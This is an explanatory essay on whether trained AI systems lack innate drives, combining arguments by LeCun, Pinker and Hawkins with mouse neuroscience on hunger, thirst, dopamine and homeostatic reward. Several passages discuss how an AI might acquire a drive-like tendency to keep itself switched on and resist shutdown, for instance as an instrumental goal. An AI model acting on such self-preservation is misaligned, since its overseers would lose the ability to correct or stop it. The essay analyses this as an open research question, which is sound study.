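# Innate drive circuits in the brain, and whether trained AI systems lack or acquire drives

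## What is the argument that AI will be intelligent but have no drives?

Animals eat, flee, court and fight because their brains motivate them to. A *drive* is a lasting source of motivation, such as hunger or fear, that sets what an animal seeks or avoids across many situations. Hunger is also *innate*, meaning that the genome specifies it and it develops without learning from the individual's experience. In mammals, innate drives depend mainly on *subcortical* structures, which lie below the *cortex*, the folded outer sheet of the brain where much learned perception, planning and knowledge resides. The most important subcortical structure here is the *hypothalamus*, a small region at the base of the brain with groups of cells that govern hunger, thirst, body temperature, sex and aggression.

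Based on this division of the brain, some neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers argue that engineers who build AI reproduce the machinery that learns but leave out the circuits that motivate. They conclude that an AI could become very intelligent and still have no urge to survive or to dominate anyone. Many of their critics agree that intelligence and motivation are different things but dispute this conclusion.

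### Intelligence as a means

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019) that AI will be intelligent but have no drives. They grant that people may turn AI into weapons and that many workers may lose their jobs to it, but they dismiss the risk that an AI will decide on its own to take over.

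Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argue that the goal itself has to come from something else. In living things it came from natural selection. Organisms with an instinct to survive and reproduce left more descendants, and the instinct is now deep in the nervous systems of even very simple creatures. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals win rank and mates, which Zador and LeCun think is why people expect intelligence and ambition to go together. AI systems never went through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate its rivals but do not create the urge to dominate.

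In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and held that the goals themselves are not part of it. He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and argued that people who expect power-hungry machines are projecting alpha-male psychology onto intelligence itself. He repeated the point in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, adding that jet planes fly better than eagles but nobody worries that they will swoop down and carry off cattle. He also argued that a designed system could as easily resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, which happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

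The horns and the jets show that a capacity can exist without the motive that usually accompanies it in nature, which is half of the argument. But horns and jets have no goals at all, whereas both of these definitions of intelligence mention a goal, so an intelligent machine at work has at least one. Philosophers distinguish a *terminal goal*, which an agent seeks for its own sake, from an *instrumental goal*, which it seeks as a means to something else. The definitions exclude terminal goals from intelligence but make the discovery of instrumental goals central to it, and staying switched on is useful for a great many ends. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pressed this objection on LeCun in a 2019 online debate that also included Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher.

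Pinker's answer to worries about badly chosen goals is hard to reconcile with his definition of intelligence. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a later essay, he dismisses the idea that an AI might flood a town because someone told it to hold the water behind a dam at a set level. He writes that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means. That may be right about the ability, but if goals lie outside intelligence, concern for the townspeople must come from outside it too. A machine could understand perfectly what the speaker meant without that understanding affecting what it does. He also observes that no program has yet made a move towards taking over the lab, but the programs he had in mind captioned photographs and played games, and could not have tried.

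Zador and LeCun infer from animals that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants, they write, live in tight cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

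Zador and LeCun cite no studies for their descriptions of elephants and orangutans, and two species that they picked themselves are a small sample. If the descriptions are accurate, the useful comparison is within each species. Male and female elephants, for example, presumably have similar intelligence but differ in how much they fight. This is decent evidence that high intelligence is not sufficient for dominance-seeking. It is not evidence about survival drives, since elephants and orangutans of both sexes avoid death, or about intelligent systems without evolved drives, since the sample includes none. Zador and LeCun also say that male elephants fight where winning brings mates, so dominance-seeking may result as much from having something to gain as from a hormone. If so, the comparison is less reassuring about machines that pursue scarce resources for someone.

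### Where the goals come from

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the brain-research company Numenta, bases the argument on a division of the brain into two parts. The "new brain" is the neocortex, which makes up about 70 percent of the brain's volume. The "old brain" consists of older structures such as the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the amygdala, which he links to several kinds of aggression. Many neuroscientists reject the idea that evolution added a new brain on top of an old one. The argument can hold without that idea, because it requires only that different parts of the brain handle learning and motivation, whichever part is older.

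According to Hawkins the neocortex learns a model of the world, and the model has no values in it. He compares it to a map. A general can use a map to surround an enemy army and a trader can use the same map to exchange goods, and nothing on the paper favours either. He illustrates the traffic between the two parts of the brain with a hungry animal:

- The older areas register hunger and signal a need for food.
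- The neocortex supplies two places where the animal has found food before. One route follows a river, and the other crosses an open field where tigers live.
- The older areas associate tigers with danger. They trigger the release of chemicals that raise the heart rate and produce the other bodily signs of fear.
- They may also release neuromodulators, chemicals that act on broad areas of the neocortex at once, and these mark the plan under consideration as one to drop.

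On this view, the neocortex does all the planning, but drives come from elsewhere in the brain. An engineer who copied only the neocortex would therefore build a system that could model the world and plan but had no drives of its own.

Hawkins does not think that such a machine would be of much use. Construction robots sent to Mars, for example, might sit in the sun all day charging their batteries, so designers will have to give intelligent machines goals through purpose-built mechanisms. He claims that goals "are not a consequence of intelligence" and will not appear on their own. He recommends distinguishing between replication, which is always dangerous, motivation, which evolution gave to animals, and intelligence, which he regards as the most benign of the three. One objection is that indigenous peoples felt secure before technologically stronger invaders destroyed them. Hawkins replies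 that greed and the desire for dominance drove the invaders, and that introduced diseases killed more people than the invaders did.

Hawkins's example of disease supports a broader claim than his argument needs. He describes bacteria and viruses as having "a drive to multiply", but neither has a nervous system, let alone a hypothalamus. If that counts as a drive, then selection can produce a drive in something with no motivational circuits.

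Hawkins lists Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the kind of safeguard that designers might build in, although the third law requires a robot to protect its own existence. He sensibly recommends only the first two as a foundation for goals, but designers might still install self-preservation for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding the expense of replacing damaged robots.

S. Abbas Raza (2015) made an earlier and blunter version of the argument in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, his answer to the Edge.org question "What do you think about machines that think?" Engineers could build an AI by writing programs for separate skills and joining them, or by deciphering the human brain and copying its structure, including its emotional centres. He argued that neither method would give the machine purposes of its own. The brain's emotional centres evolved to serve a body with particular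 needs, and an AI would presumably need very different things to survive. Only reproduction with variation and natural selection could fit desires to the new creature, and nobody proposes to run that process. The machine would therefore have whatever values its makers chose.

The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, answered the same question more cautiously. He wrote that animals are motivated intelligences that can take action, and that AIs were not yet. Their motivations were trivial and not informed by a comprehensive picture of the world, and they could take only a narrow range of actions, such as running a refinery or turning a furnace on and off. He thought that turning them into motivated agents would be insane, which implies that he thought it possible. Two of these limits, the poor world picture and the narrow range of actions, concern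 ability, and engineers can remove them without trying to change motivation.

### The argument as four premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step. Put together from their texts, it needs four premises:

1. In animals, dedicated circuits that evolution built create the drives.
2. These circuits are separate from the machinery of learning.
3. AI training reproduces only the machinery of learning.
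4. There is no other route to a drive.

The conclusion is that an AI has no drives unless someone installs them.

Everyone quoted above holds some form of premise 1. Pinker refers to a circuit in the limbic brain, an older term for a set of structures involved in emotion, while Zador and LeCun refer to hardwired instincts. Zador's scientific work addresses what he calls the genomic bottleneck, the limit that a genome's small information capacity sets on inherited wiring.

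Premise 2 is mainly Hawkins's, and he does not hold to it consistently. His book urges people to side with the neocortex against the older brain, and he asks whether the future should belong to "intelligence and its desire to understand the world". That phrase gives intelligence a desire, which a map does not have. Either human curiosity comes from older brain structures, and the contest he describes is between two old drives, or learning in the neocortex can produce something that works like a motive.

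Premise 3 is harder to apply to real systems than it looks. Hawkins is describing a future machine that works like the neocortex, and he denies that anything people called AI when he wrote was intelligent. Many existing systems, though, learn with a *reward function*, a rule that scores outcomes and so determines what training pushes the system towards. A program that learns chess by playing might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In animals, the hypothalamus and brainstem do part of this job, so such a system already has a simple counterpart to the part of the brain that engineers have supposedly left out. Defenders of the argument can reply that this is what they mean by installing a goal, and that a score for winning at chess includes nothing about survival.

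The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Without it, the other three show only that machines will not acquire drives the way animals did. Only Raza states it outright, and he asserts it more than he defends it. Natural selection keeps the variants that do well and discards the rest, and training similarly adjusts a network according to how well it does. They differ in many ways, but someone who thinks that natural selection can produce purposes and training never could needs to explain which difference matters. Hawkins allows that people learn some of their goals, such as their culture's idea of a successful life, and that a machine's goals could be learned too, but he assumes that designers would decide what the machine learned to pursue. The word "installs" in the conclusion obscures this assumption, because an engineer who trains a system on a score chooses the score but does not directly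 choose every tendency that training produces.

The conclusion is also close to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any terminal goal. People who fear AI and people who dismiss that fear both argue that intelligence is separate from goals, so agreeing on this point does not settle their dispute.

### What would count as a drive in a machine

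Whether an AI has drives is a different question from whether it has feelings. Pinker describes motivation as a kind of feedback and control, in which a system compares the current state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this in a very small way, and nobody supposes it feels cold. A machine could likewise work to keep itself running while feeling nothing. Hawkins thinks a machine could also be conscious without a drive to keep itself running. He expects some future machines to be conscious, because he thinks any system that learns a model of the world and continuously remembers and recalls the model's states will be conscious. He also thinks that without fear or sorrow these machines would not care if people switched them off.

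"Would not care" there means both that the machine would feel no distress and that it would do nothing to prevent the shutdown. The first claim bears on whether people owe the machine anything. The second bears on safety, and it does not follow from the first. Zador and LeCun also treat feeling and drives as separate when they write that even a sentient AI would not want to take over the world.

For trained systems, it is useful to have a weaker term than "drive". A *drive-like disposition* is a tendency that persists across tasks, competes with other aims, and is more than a step the system worked out for its current task. Each of these features can be tested. The term does not imply that the system feels anything.

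**Does it persist across tasks?** Hunger affects a person at work, on a walk and in conversation. A tendency that appears only when one kind of request calls for it is more likely to be part of how the system handles that request than to be a drive.

A drive competes with other aims. Tooby recalls being stuck halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his terror of falling worked against his need to climb on to safety. A system that keeps itself running only when doing so doesn't interfere with its other aims shows little evidence of a drive to survive.

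One way to tell a drive from an instrumental goal is to check whether it persists when it no longer serves the task. In his foreword to *A Thousand Brains*, the biologist Richard Dawkins notes that the appetite for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce and valuable, and it still draws people to cake now that sugar is plentiful. Hawkins's Mars robots have to charge their batteries in order to build, so charging is an instrumental goal. If they kept lying in the sun with full batteries instead of building, charging would have become more like an appetite.

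The last of these tests best distinguishes a drive from a calculation. A machine with no standing urge to survive may still work out, in each new task, that it must stay switched on to finish. It will then show the same behaviour in every task, and may give up other things to stay on. To tell whether it has a drive, an experimenter has to remove the reason for staying on and see whether the behaviour stops. This is simple enough with a robot and a battery gauge, but much harder with a system whose aims nobody has written down, because the experimenter may not know every purpose that staying on could serve.

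## How do innate brain circuits create a drive and teach the rest of the brain to serve it?

The argument that AI will have no drives starts from the premise that animals' drives come from dedicated circuits built by evolution. Neuroscientists can now test this premise in mice by activating, silencing or killing one type of cell in a living animal and watching how its behaviour changes. If a small group of cells creates a drive, activating those cells should produce the motivated behaviour in an animal that doesn't need it, and destroying them should end the behaviour in an animal that does. For hunger, activating such cells clearly makes mice eat when they don't need food. Destroying the cells stops adult mice from eating, but not newborns.

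### Hunger in the hypothalamus

The arcuate nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the hypothalamus, contains two intermingled types of neuron that influence eating. AgRP neurons, named for the agouti-related peptide they release, promote it, while POMC neurons, which make the protein pro-opiomelanocortin, restrain it.

AgRP neurons track the body's energy supply by responding to glucose, insulin and ghrelin in the blood. Ghrelin is a hormone that comes mostly from the empty stomach. The neurons also have receptors for leptin, a hormone that fat cells secrete, and leptin makes them less active, according to the review *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*. When an animal goes without food, its leptin falls, its ghrelin rises, and its AgRP neurons fire more. In the recordings in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC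 neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, AgRP firing climbs slowly over the day and drops quickly when a mouse feeds.

Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011), in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, tested what AgRP neurons do in well-fed mice. They used optogenetics, a method of controlling chosen neurons with light. A virus carried the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the AgRP neurons, and blue light through an implant in the skull made them fire. The mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. Activating only 800 of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain was enough to cause this. The mice ate nearly as much in an hour as mice eat in the hour after a 24-hour fast. According to a news item from the American Oil Chemists' Society, *How to control eating behavior--in mice* (2011), they ate about 20 times as much as control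 mice.

The virus infects a different number of cells in each animal, and mice with more light-sensitive AgRP neurons ate more. Faster light pulses and longer stimulation also increased eating. Stimulating the POMC neurons for a day cut food intake by nearly 40 percent and body weight by 7 percent. Aponte and colleagues found that stimulating AgRP neurons still made mice overeat when the pathway through which POMC neurons act was blocked, so the effect did not seem to depend only on AgRP neurons inhibiting POMC neurons.

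"Without training," in the title of their paper, means that the mice did not have to learn to eat when the light came on. They ate rather than drank the first time they experienced it, so the connection between AgRP neurons and eating was already there. But the mice were adults who had eaten all their lives, and they knew where their food was. The lead researcher, Scott Sternson, described a resting mouse that woke up, rubbed its face, stretched its legs and walked over to its food cup before it started eating. This is more flexible than a reflex such as a sneeze. The AgRP neurons gave the mouse a motive to eat, and it used its existing skills and knowledge to act on it.

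In *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*, Luquet, Perez, Hnasko and colleagues (2005) tested whether mice need these neurons by killing them with diphtheria toxin. Mouse cells resist the toxin because they lack the human form of the receptor it uses to enter cells. The researchers inserted the gene for the human receptor into the mouse gene for AgRP, so that in the brain only AgRP neurons made the receptor. They could then kill those neurons in mice of any age with an injection that ordinary mice tolerate.

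Adult mice's food intake fell below 20 percent of normal within seven days of one injection into muscle, or within five days if they had two. By then they had lost about 20 percent of their body weight, and the researchers had to euthanise them. The mice could still drink from the same kind of tube that delivered the liquid food, and they drank more water than before. Feeding them through a tube into the stomach kept them alive, so they were dying because they did not eat.

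Newborn mice tolerated the loss of most of their AgRP neurons. The researchers injected pups with toxin in their first days of life and examined their brains nine weeks later. About 85 percent of the AgRP neurons in the arcuate nucleus had gone, with an average of 9.7 left per section of tissue against 78 in control mice. Yet these mice weighed only about 11 percent less than controls and ate as much as they did, both normally and after a 12-hour fast. If the few surviving neurons had been sustaining feeding, a second dose of toxin in adulthood should have caused starvation. But five of seven mice survived a dose into the brain and five of eight survived a dose into muscle, so in most of these animals something else had taken over the neurons' role in feeding.

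Luquet and colleagues suggested that other parts of the feeding network compensate if the loss comes early enough, but they did not identify the cells involved or show whether the compensation requires anything like learning. It could just as well come from chemical signals that strengthen other inherited connections. The result is therefore compatible with the premise that evolved circuits create drives, but it rules out a simple version in which each drive depends on one irreplaceable group of cells.

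The starvation in adults also has more than one possible explanation. AgRP neurons normally inhibit the parabrachial nucleus, a hindbrain area that handles taste and signals from the internal organs. *Plasticity of the Melanocortin System* attributes the starvation to the loss of this inhibition. An animal might then refuse food because an unchecked signal suppresses eating, rather than because it merely lacks appetite. The stimulation experiment is therefore better evidence than the killing experiment of what the neurons contribute.

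### Why hunger is unpleasant

Hunger could motivate an animal by making food more attractive or by being unpleasant until the animal eats. Betley, Sternson and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, tested the second possibility in mice. The mice learned to avoid cues paired with activation of AgRP neurons, and to prefer flavours and places paired with inhibition of those neurons. The learned preference is an example of negative reinforcement, in which an animal learns to repeat whatever reduces an unpleasant state.

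The same researchers recorded AgRP neurons during normal behaviour and found that their activity dropped as soon as the mouse detected food, before the food could have replenished anything. This helps explain how hunger could teach a mouse to find food. Because the drop comes just after the mouse has done something that led to a meal, the brain can associate relief with the smells, places and actions of the last few seconds.

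If AgRP neurons go quiet at the sight of food, something else has to keep the mouse eating. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports that stimulating the neurons before a meal was enough to make mice eat afterwards and prefer the food they ate. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* traces this lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, another substance that the neurons release. The hunger signal builds up in about 4 minutes of stimulation and fades over about 47. AgRP activity is unpleasant in itself, but this is compatible with it also making food more rewarding for a while afterwards. AOCS reports that the mice in the 2011 experiment stopped eating as soon as the light went off, which seems to conflict with a lasting signal, but those mice had already been eating for an hour.

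### Thirst, attack and defence

Thirst works in a similar way. The relevant cells are in the subfornical organ, a small structure near the hypothalamus that samples the blood directly because it has no blood–brain barrier. Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015), in *Thirst driving and suppressing signals encoded by distinct neural populations*, found two types of neuron there and used light to control each separately. Activating one type made mice drink intensely and at once, even when they had already drunk enough, and the effect was specific to water. Activating the other type suppressed drinking, and The Scientist reported that even parched mice then turned away from available water. According to *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement*, activating the thirst neurons also rapidly raises blood pressure, so this kind of drive prepares the body as well as changing behaviour.

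Unlike hunger, aggression has no obvious bodily deficit behind it, but the hypothalamus can produce it too. Lin, Boyle, Dollar and colleagues (2011), in *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, used light to activate neurons in part of the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. Males normally attack other males, but these mice also attacked females, castrated males and an inflated glove. Silencing the same area reduced normal fighting between males. Attacks were harder to trigger when a male was already mating, and increasingly so as mating went on. When drives compete, one can therefore suppress another within a small area of the brain.

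A mouse usually relies on smell and other senses to decide whom to attack. Stimulating the circuit directly bypasses that decision, so the mouse can attack even a glove. The circuit can produce the urge to attack without selecting a sensible target.

Some innate defences include both the trigger and the response. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid innate defensive responses of mice to looming visual stimuli*, showed mice a dark disc that expanded on a screen overhead, like the outline of a diving bird. The mice either began to escape within a second or froze for a long time. Laboratory mice have never met a hawk, so they presumably did not learn this. Changing the size, speed or contrast of the image changed how often they reacted. The genome seems to provide a rough detector for something large and dark coming from above, which is easier to specify than a concept of a predator. This response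 is less like a drive than hunger is, because it depends on a brief stimulus, but it shows that inherited wiring can connect a visual pattern directly to a defensive response.

Unlike mice, people can describe what the stimulation feels like. Parvizi, Veit, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*, stimulated an area near the ventromedial hypothalamus in a patient with electrodes in the brain. The patient reported profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger, although animal experiments might have suggested rage. Single pulses in the hypothalamus also produced responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus and several areas of cortex involved in emotion and decisions.

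This result comes from a single patient, and electrical stimulation, unlike the optogenetic methods researchers use in mice, affects every cell and fibre near the electrode. Still, it suggests that the human hypothalamus does more than regulate temperature and appetite. Shame usually involves beliefs about what other people think, and nobody supposes that the hypothalamus holds such beliefs. Stimulation plausibly produced a basic state of distress, which the rest of the brain turned into shame using its learned knowledge of social life.

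### How dopamine teaches

To satisfy its urge to eat, a mouse has to learn which places have food and which actions lead there, and these differ for every mouse. Most neuroscientists think that dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release across much of the forebrain, is central to this learning.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, brought together recordings from monkeys and a method from computer science. When a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice, its dopamine neurons fired in a burst. After the monkey had learned that a cue always preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dipped below its normal rate at the moment when the juice was due. Dopamine firing therefore did not follow reward itself. It followed the *reward prediction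 error*, which is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward predicted:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward received now, and V(state) is the amount of future reward that the animal has learned to expect from its present situation. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. When δ is positive, things have turned out better than expected, and the animal raises the value of the situation it was just in; when δ is negative, it lowers that value.

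Suppose a light always precedes a drop of juice worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the learner corrects its prediction by half of each error. The light's value starts at 0.

- On the first trial the juice produces an error of 1 − 0 = 1, so the value of the light rises to 0.5.
- On the second trial the error at the juice is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75.
- After many trials the value is close to 1, and the juice produces almost no error.
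- The light itself now produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, because nothing predicted when it would come on.
- If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

These match the recorded burst at the cue, lack of response to the juice and dip when the juice is missing. The same rule can also give value to earlier events. If a sound reliably precedes the light, the sound will acquire a value of about 0.9, and whatever precedes the sound will acquire about 0.81. An animal can thus learn to value events several steps removed from anything it needs.

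The match between the recordings and the formula does not prove that dopamine causes learning. Steinberg, Keiflin, Boivin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, using an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts sugar, it learns very little about a second cue that appears alongside the first, because the sugar is no longer a surprise. When the researchers created an artificial prediction error by using light to activate dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

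Researchers disagree about whether dopamine is only a signal for correcting predictions. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes *wanting*, the pull that a reward or its cue has on behaviour, from *liking*, the pleasure of getting it. Rats lick their lips when something tastes sweet and gape when it tastes bitter, so an experimenter can estimate liking from their faces. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson examined rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant areas of their brains. The rats did not eat unless someone fed them, but they showed normal signs of enjoying sugar solution placed in their mouths. Dopamine therefore seems to matter for wanting but not much for liking. On Berridge's account, it also affects a cue's immediate pull on an animal.

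### Reward as a return towards balance

The formula for δ takes the reward r as given. In an artificial agent, an engineer writes the rule that produces r, but an animal has to generate r internally. It can't assign a fixed value to each food or drink, because water is worth much more to a thirsty mouse than to one that has just drunk.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that reward is the reduction in the body's distance from a set point, the level of a bodily quantity such as blood sugar or temperature that the body tends to maintain. In their model a drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward is the drive before an outcome minus the drive after it. If the set point is 10 and the drive is the squared distance from it, then a meal that raises the level by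 2 units has these values:

| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

With a set point of 10, a 2-unit meal is worth 12 to an animal at level 6 but nothing to an animal at level 9, which would end up as far above the set point as it started below it. At level 10, the same meal is worth −4, so eating is a punishment. More generally, a meal of k units is worth k(2d − k) to an animal whose level is d below the set point. For a given d, this value is highest when the meal exactly fills the gap.

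In this model, an animal that starves itself to enjoy its next meal more ends up with less reward overall. Letting its level fall from 10 to 6 gives it a reward of −16, and returning to 10 gives it back exactly 16. Because later rewards count for less, that 16 is worth only 14.4 when γ is 0.9, so the animal loses 1.6 in total. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that when future rewards count for less than present ones, an agent that maximises this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time.

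Several experiments fit the idea that a need determines the value of what satisfies it. *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters* describes recordings from the amygdala in mice. After several days of restricted food, 42.3 percent of the neurons in one cluster responded to food rewards. After 24 hours of unlimited food, the five mice chose to consume the same rewards 5.3 times on average, down from 9.6, and those neurons responded much less. *Appetite controlled by a cholecystokinin nucleus of the solitary tract to hypothalamus* describes experiments that used light to activate a pathway that normally signals fullness. Hungry mice came to prefer the part of a chamber where the light switched this pathway on, though they got no food there. Well-fed mice had no preference, so a signal of fullness seems to be valuable only to an animal that is short of food.

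The model is less convincing as an account of all reward. People eat dessert when they are full, and rats will work for saccharin, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a food will do for the body, so sweetness can produce reward even when no sugar follows. That fits the drop in AgRP activity at the sight of food. It is harder to say what the set point would be for fighting or mating, and a mouse that runs from an expanding shadow does not appear to be correcting a deficit.

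Researchers also only partly understand how a need changes dopamine signals. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* follows thirst signals from the subfornical organ to several areas of the hypothalamus, and concludes that combining these findings into a full account of how thirst affects behaviour is still difficult. The formula describes what the reward signal should depend on, but nobody has traced every connection that produces that signal.

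### The salt experiment

Under the prediction-error rule, an animal stores values it learned from past outcomes. *Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational 'wanting'* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested whether a drive can change the value of something without new learning.

Researchers taught rats that when one metal lever slid into the cage, a jet of water about as salty as the Dead Sea would enter their mouths. Another lever predicted sugar. The liquid came whether or not the rats pressed the lever. They learned to approach the sugar lever and move away from the salt lever. The researchers then gave them injections that depleted their bodies of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the salt lever next appeared, with no salt water following it, the rats rushed to it, jumped on it and gnawed it, even though they had only ever found water that salty disgusting.

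A stored value cannot explain this. Suppose the salt water had a reward of −1 during training, so that the lever's value had fallen to about −1. That value could rise only after a positive prediction error, which requires something better than expected to follow the lever. Nothing had followed the lever in the new state, so the old value should still have sent the rats to the far side of the cage. A habit, meaning a stored tendency to respond to a cue in a certain way, would have done the same, because the rats had practised only retreat.

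A stored-value explanation could include the state of the body in the description of the situation, so that "lever while short of sodium" is different from "lever while well supplied". The lever would then have no negative value for rats short of sodium, but it would have no positive value either, since they had never been in that combined situation. They might have generalised from hunger, having noticed that food becomes more attractive when they lack it. But they would still have to know that this lever meant salt and that their bodies lacked salt, and an explanation that depends on this knowledge no longer relies on a stored value for the lever.

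More likely, the rats learned during training that the lever predicted the taste of strong salt, as well as how bad it was, and when the lever reappeared, some part of the brain evaluated the expected taste against the body's current needs. Since the rats had never experienced sodium deficiency before, the link between a lack of sodium and an attraction to salt must be innate. *Brain sodium sensing for regulation of thirst, salt appetite, and blood pressure* (Hiyama, 2024) describes separate neurons for thirst and for salt appetite in the subfornical organ, which shows that a specific circuit for this need exists. The experiment did not identify the circuit that turned the memory of the salt lever into an attraction, although Robinson and Berridge found more activity in dopamine-related areas, including the midbrain's ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens.

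Homeostatic reward alone cannot explain this experiment. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, salt water becomes rewarding as soon as the body lacks sodium, but the reward arrives only with the salt. To explain why the lever attracted the rats before any salt came, the model must also include a learned prediction of the outcome, which the animal can re-evaluate whenever its body changes.

### Wants that no gene specifies

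Animals want many things that their genes could not specify in advance, such as eating in a particular place. In *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning*, researchers fasted mice and fed them in a particular chamber. When the mice were later full, they ate more in that chamber than other mice did. The researchers concluded that the effect came mainly from the reward of food in that place, not from a memory of being hungry there.

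AgRP neurons contribute to this kind of learning. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* reports that mice acquired the habit of eating in the chamber only if they had been hungry during training. Artificially activating the AgRP neurons throughout training did not strengthen the habit, but switching off the stimulation during training did. We would expect this if the fall in hunger strengthens the habit. *AgRP neuron activity promotes associations between sensory and nutritive signals* reports that AgRP activity also strengthens preferences for flavours that come with nutrients, though by somewhat different means in male and female mice.

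Learned wants can also attach to objects that have no use of their own. John Wolfe (1936), in *Effectiveness of token-rewards for chimpanzees*, taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a machine that gave them grapes. The chimpanzees then worked to get the chips, and learned to prefer chips that bought grapes to chips that bought nothing. The prediction-error rule can explain this, since the value of the grape spreads back to the chip and then to the work that earns it. The chimpanzees inherited the reward from food and learned everything that connected it to the chip.

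Money works in a similar way for people, though the chain is far longer and people have a great deal of explicit knowledge about what money can buy. Most of its value is instrumental, and people stop wanting a banknote when they learn that no shop will accept it. But a person may go on accumulating money long after they have any plan to spend it, even at the expense of sleep, friends or health. That want meets the tests for a drive-like disposition because it persists across situations, competes with other aims and no longer serves its original purpose. Evolved circuits helped to produce it, but none of them is specific to money.

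## Is motivation in the brain separate from learned intelligence?

A hungry mouse's urge to eat and its memory of where the food is could be separate in several senses. They are separate in origin if the urge comes from the genome and the memory from experience, in anatomy if they depend on cells in different parts of the brain, and in operation if each can work without the other. Even if they were separate in origin and anatomy, the mouse would still need both to get a meal.

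The argument that AI will have no drives depends on drives and learning having separate origins and anatomy in the brain. Otherwise, engineers could not copy the machinery of learning without also copying drives. The argument also depends on learning working at least partly independently of drives. If the learning parts of a brain need drives to become intelligent, anyone who builds a machine like them will have to supply a substitute for those drives.

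### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has worked out this division in unusual detail. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post in his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that he last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He calls this part the *learning subsystem*, and it consists of:

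- the cortex, in a broad sense that includes the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory
- the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions and learn from reward
- the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which helps to coordinate movement

Byrnes groups part of the amygdala with the cortex and the other part with the striatum, so all of it falls in the learning subsystem. The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*, which supplies the innate drives.

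The cortex and striatum make up about 80 percent of the brain and the cerebellum about 10 percent. Until July 2024 Byrnes put the learning side at 96 percent of the brain. He lowered the figure when he removed the thalamus, which exchanges signals with the cortex, and the pallidum, a neighbour of the striatum that he now thinks is partly an extension of the brainstem. He calculates the percentage by adding up the volumes of the structures he assigns to the learning side. Nobody has measured how much of the brain learns from scratch, so the figure is not itself evidence for the division.

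In Byrnes's sense, part of a brain learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. An artificial neural network with random initial connection strengths also learns from scratch. Any memory store does too, because it is useless until it holds some memories, and Byrnes thinks of the whole cortex as an elaborate memory store.

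In his view, the cortex learns from scratch but is not a blank slate, because the genome still specifies the rules by which connections change, the large-scale wiring between areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. Even 50,000 different learning rules in 50,000 patches of cortex would count as learning from scratch. What an animal learns this way need not come from its surroundings. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no recipe for singing one. The learning parts of its brain could find the recipe by trial and error, and people would rightly call the resulting song innate.

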